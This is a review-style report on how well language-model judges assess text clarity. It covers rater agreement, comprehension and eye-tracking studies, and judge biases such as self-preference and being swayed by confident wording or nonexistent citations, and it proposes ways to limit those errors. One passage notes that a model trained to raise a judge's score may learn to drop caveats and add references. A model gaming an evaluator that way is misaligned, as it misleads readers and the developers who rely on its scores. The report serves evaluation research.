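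Expert raters aren't necessarily more consistent. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, experts and models ranked 300 summaries of cancer research for relevance. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.11 among the experts, 0.36 among the models and 0.16 between the two groups. The models agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other, but the experts' agreement was very low. Relevance is also a different quality from clarity.

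Judges and formulas can even disagree about the direction of a trend. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) applied Cachola and colleagues' three prompts to every abstract from the NeurIPS conference between 1987 and 2024. The abstracts became steadily harder to read by every traditional formula. Scores from six model judges changed little until 2022, then improved sharply as researchers began to use language models for editing. The paper attributes this improvement to judges giving model-edited prose higher scores for its surface smoothness. The abstracts may also have become clearer in ways that formulas miss. The comparison didn't include human readers, who would be needed to settle the question.

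### Whether readers understand the text

Asking people questions about a text's content is a better test of clarity than asking them whether the text is clear. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, did both. They used 50 medical abstracts, each with a plain-language summary written by a person, and had language models write six more summaries of each abstract. The 150 participants had no medical training.

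Participants rated the human and model summaries about equally for simplicity and coherence. The model summaries were easier to read according to the readability formulas, but participants answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries. Summaries from the models told to write as simply as possible got the lowest simplicity ratings.

Summaries that readers rated higher still tended to produce more correct answers, and this held for all five qualities they rated. Faithfulness had the strongest relation with comprehension and simplicity the weakest, though the differences were small. Only one of ten automated scores reliably predicted comprehension. It checks whether a summary contains the answers to questions about its source. Guo and colleagues didn't test a judge with a clarity rubric, but one might well have rated the model versions higher,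 because the human summaries come from a collection that Cachola and colleagues' judge rated only 2.23 out of 5 on average.

Models can still make texts easier to understand. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read difficult texts on subjects such as law and biology, either in the original or in a version simplified by a model. Readers of the simplified versions had better comprehension results. This is compatible with the finding of Guo and colleagues, who compared the model's text with a person's attempt at plain language rather than with a difficult original.

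Adapting a text to one reader may help more than making it simpler in general. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study with 50 lay readers, found that they understood summaries personalised by a model better than fixed summaries written by experts, and also thought the personalised ones were better. But personalisation can increase the risk of invented content, so a clearer text may need more checking for accuracy.

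Model judges may be poor stand-ins for readers because they have less trouble reading than people do. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* had four models play patients who had just received the written summary a hospital provides when they leave, and compared the models' answers with those of 99 people. On several questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost certain to answer that it had found the information, while most people answered that the summary didn't provide it clearly or that they didn't know.

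Eye movements provide a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, recorded 638 adults reading news paragraphs, some in the original and some in a version that language teachers had simplified. Simplification saved native speakers about 12 milliseconds per word and other readers about 32. Formulas, commercial tools and leading language models all predicted these gains poorly. The best predictor overall was surprisal, or how unexpected a word is given the words before it. A program can compute surprisal from a small language model's probabilities without asking the model for a judgement. However, readers can still misunderstand a text that they read quickly.

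### What sways a judge

The self-preference mentioned at the start of this report is hard to measure, because a judge that gives its own answers high scores may simply write better answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore compared the judges' scores with human scores for the same answers. In simplified form, their model is

judge's score = a + b × human score + own-model bonus + same-family bonus

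Suppose a is 0, b is 0.8 and the bonus for a judge's own answers is 0.25. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge will score the one from another developer's model 0.40 and its own 0.65.

The real bonuses were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same company. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly than others. A bonus of around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 could change which of two good models ranked higher, because most of the average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.00. All nine judges are now old, so the size of the bonus may be different for current ones.

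Longer answers also got higher scores, but this link almost disappeared once Spiliopoulou and colleagues accounted for the human scores. People had also preferred the longer answers, perhaps because they were more complete. The link is weaker evidence of bias than an experiment that changes how long an answer seems without changing its content.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports experiments of this second kind. Judges compared pairs of summaries, first without extra information and then with labels stating whether a language model had written each one. Some labels were correct, some were swapped, and some summaries had an impressive but meaningless badge. Labels and badges changed both the judges' verdicts and their reasons. Cues suggesting thoroughness or confidence swayed judges even when the two summaries were identical.

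Tapwal and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which signs of authority influenced model judges. An added reference can be such a sign, even if the cited work doesn't exist. In another experiment they review, model judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, while people didn't.

These preferences do the most damage when one judge rates both clarity and truth. For example, a judge may rate "Sales rose by 20% (Lee 2024)" as both clearer and better supported than "Sales rose by about 20%, though the records are incomplete", even if Lee 2024 does not exist. A developer who sees two high scores will take them for two pieces of evidence, but both come from the same false reference. If the developer then trains a model to score higher, the model may learn to drop its caveats and add more references.

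### The case against judges, and four replies

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted model judges before establishing what the judges measure. The usual evidence is that a judge's scores correlate with human ratings, which is convincing only if the human ratings are sound. Definitions of the qualities being rated, such as fluency, often vary, and when human raters are unsure, the correlation can look higher than it should. People and model judges may also use different rating methods. For one standard set of news summaries, people compared five summaries side by side, while later studies had model judges rate them singly or in pairs.

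They also argue that judges often score a quality by a different definition from the rubric's and mix it up with other qualities, for example by letting relevance affect a fluency score. A judge's scores for four qualities may therefore provide much less than four separate measurements.

This criticism seems largely right about clarity, because raters agree so little and their impressions often differ from how well people understand the text. But it also applies to readability formulas, which usually agree with readers even less. Developers who need to check thousands of texts can't test each one on people, so they need ways to limit the errors these measures introduce.

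**Calibration on human labels.** A developer can have people rate a sample and compare their ratings with the judge's. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this for 17 judges and eight human raters on 1,600 news summaries, using a statistical model that separates the quality of a summary from the severity of the rater. If a judge is consistently one point too harsh, the developer can add a point. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated extra score a judge gives to text from its own model family. Neither correction helps if the judge ranks the texts in the wrong order. Calibrating on comprehension questions would be better still, at least for a small sample.

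**Panels from different developers.** If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 10% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time. Mixing developers should reduce family preference, but it can't remove a bias toward confident prose that all the models share. This is a concern because, on the cancer summaries, the models agreed with one another much more than with the experts.

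**A narrow yes-or-no question**, such as "Does the text explain every abbreviation?", leaves less room for interpretation than "How clear is this text?" Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models on questions with two possible verdicts, and the larger models generally agreed well with the human labels. But most of the questions were about harmful content, and one person supplied all the labels, so the result may not carry over to clarity. A list of narrow questions can also miss a problem that nobody thought to include. Tapwal and colleagues require the judge to write down its evidence for each criterion, with quotations, before it gives any score, and then to score from those notes alone. This made judges markedly less sensitive to misleading labels.

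Code can recompute the percentage and look up Lee 2024 before the judge sees the text. The developer can then remove the references and ask the judge only about clarity, so that an impressive citation can't raise the score. The clarity and accuracy scores should also stay separate, because a text with 5 for clarity and 1 for accuracy has the same average as one with 3 for both, but nobody should publish the first until someone has corrected it. If a writer or model then revises the text for clarity, the developer has to rerun the code checks, because edits for coherence can introduce errors, as they did in the explanations of predictions.
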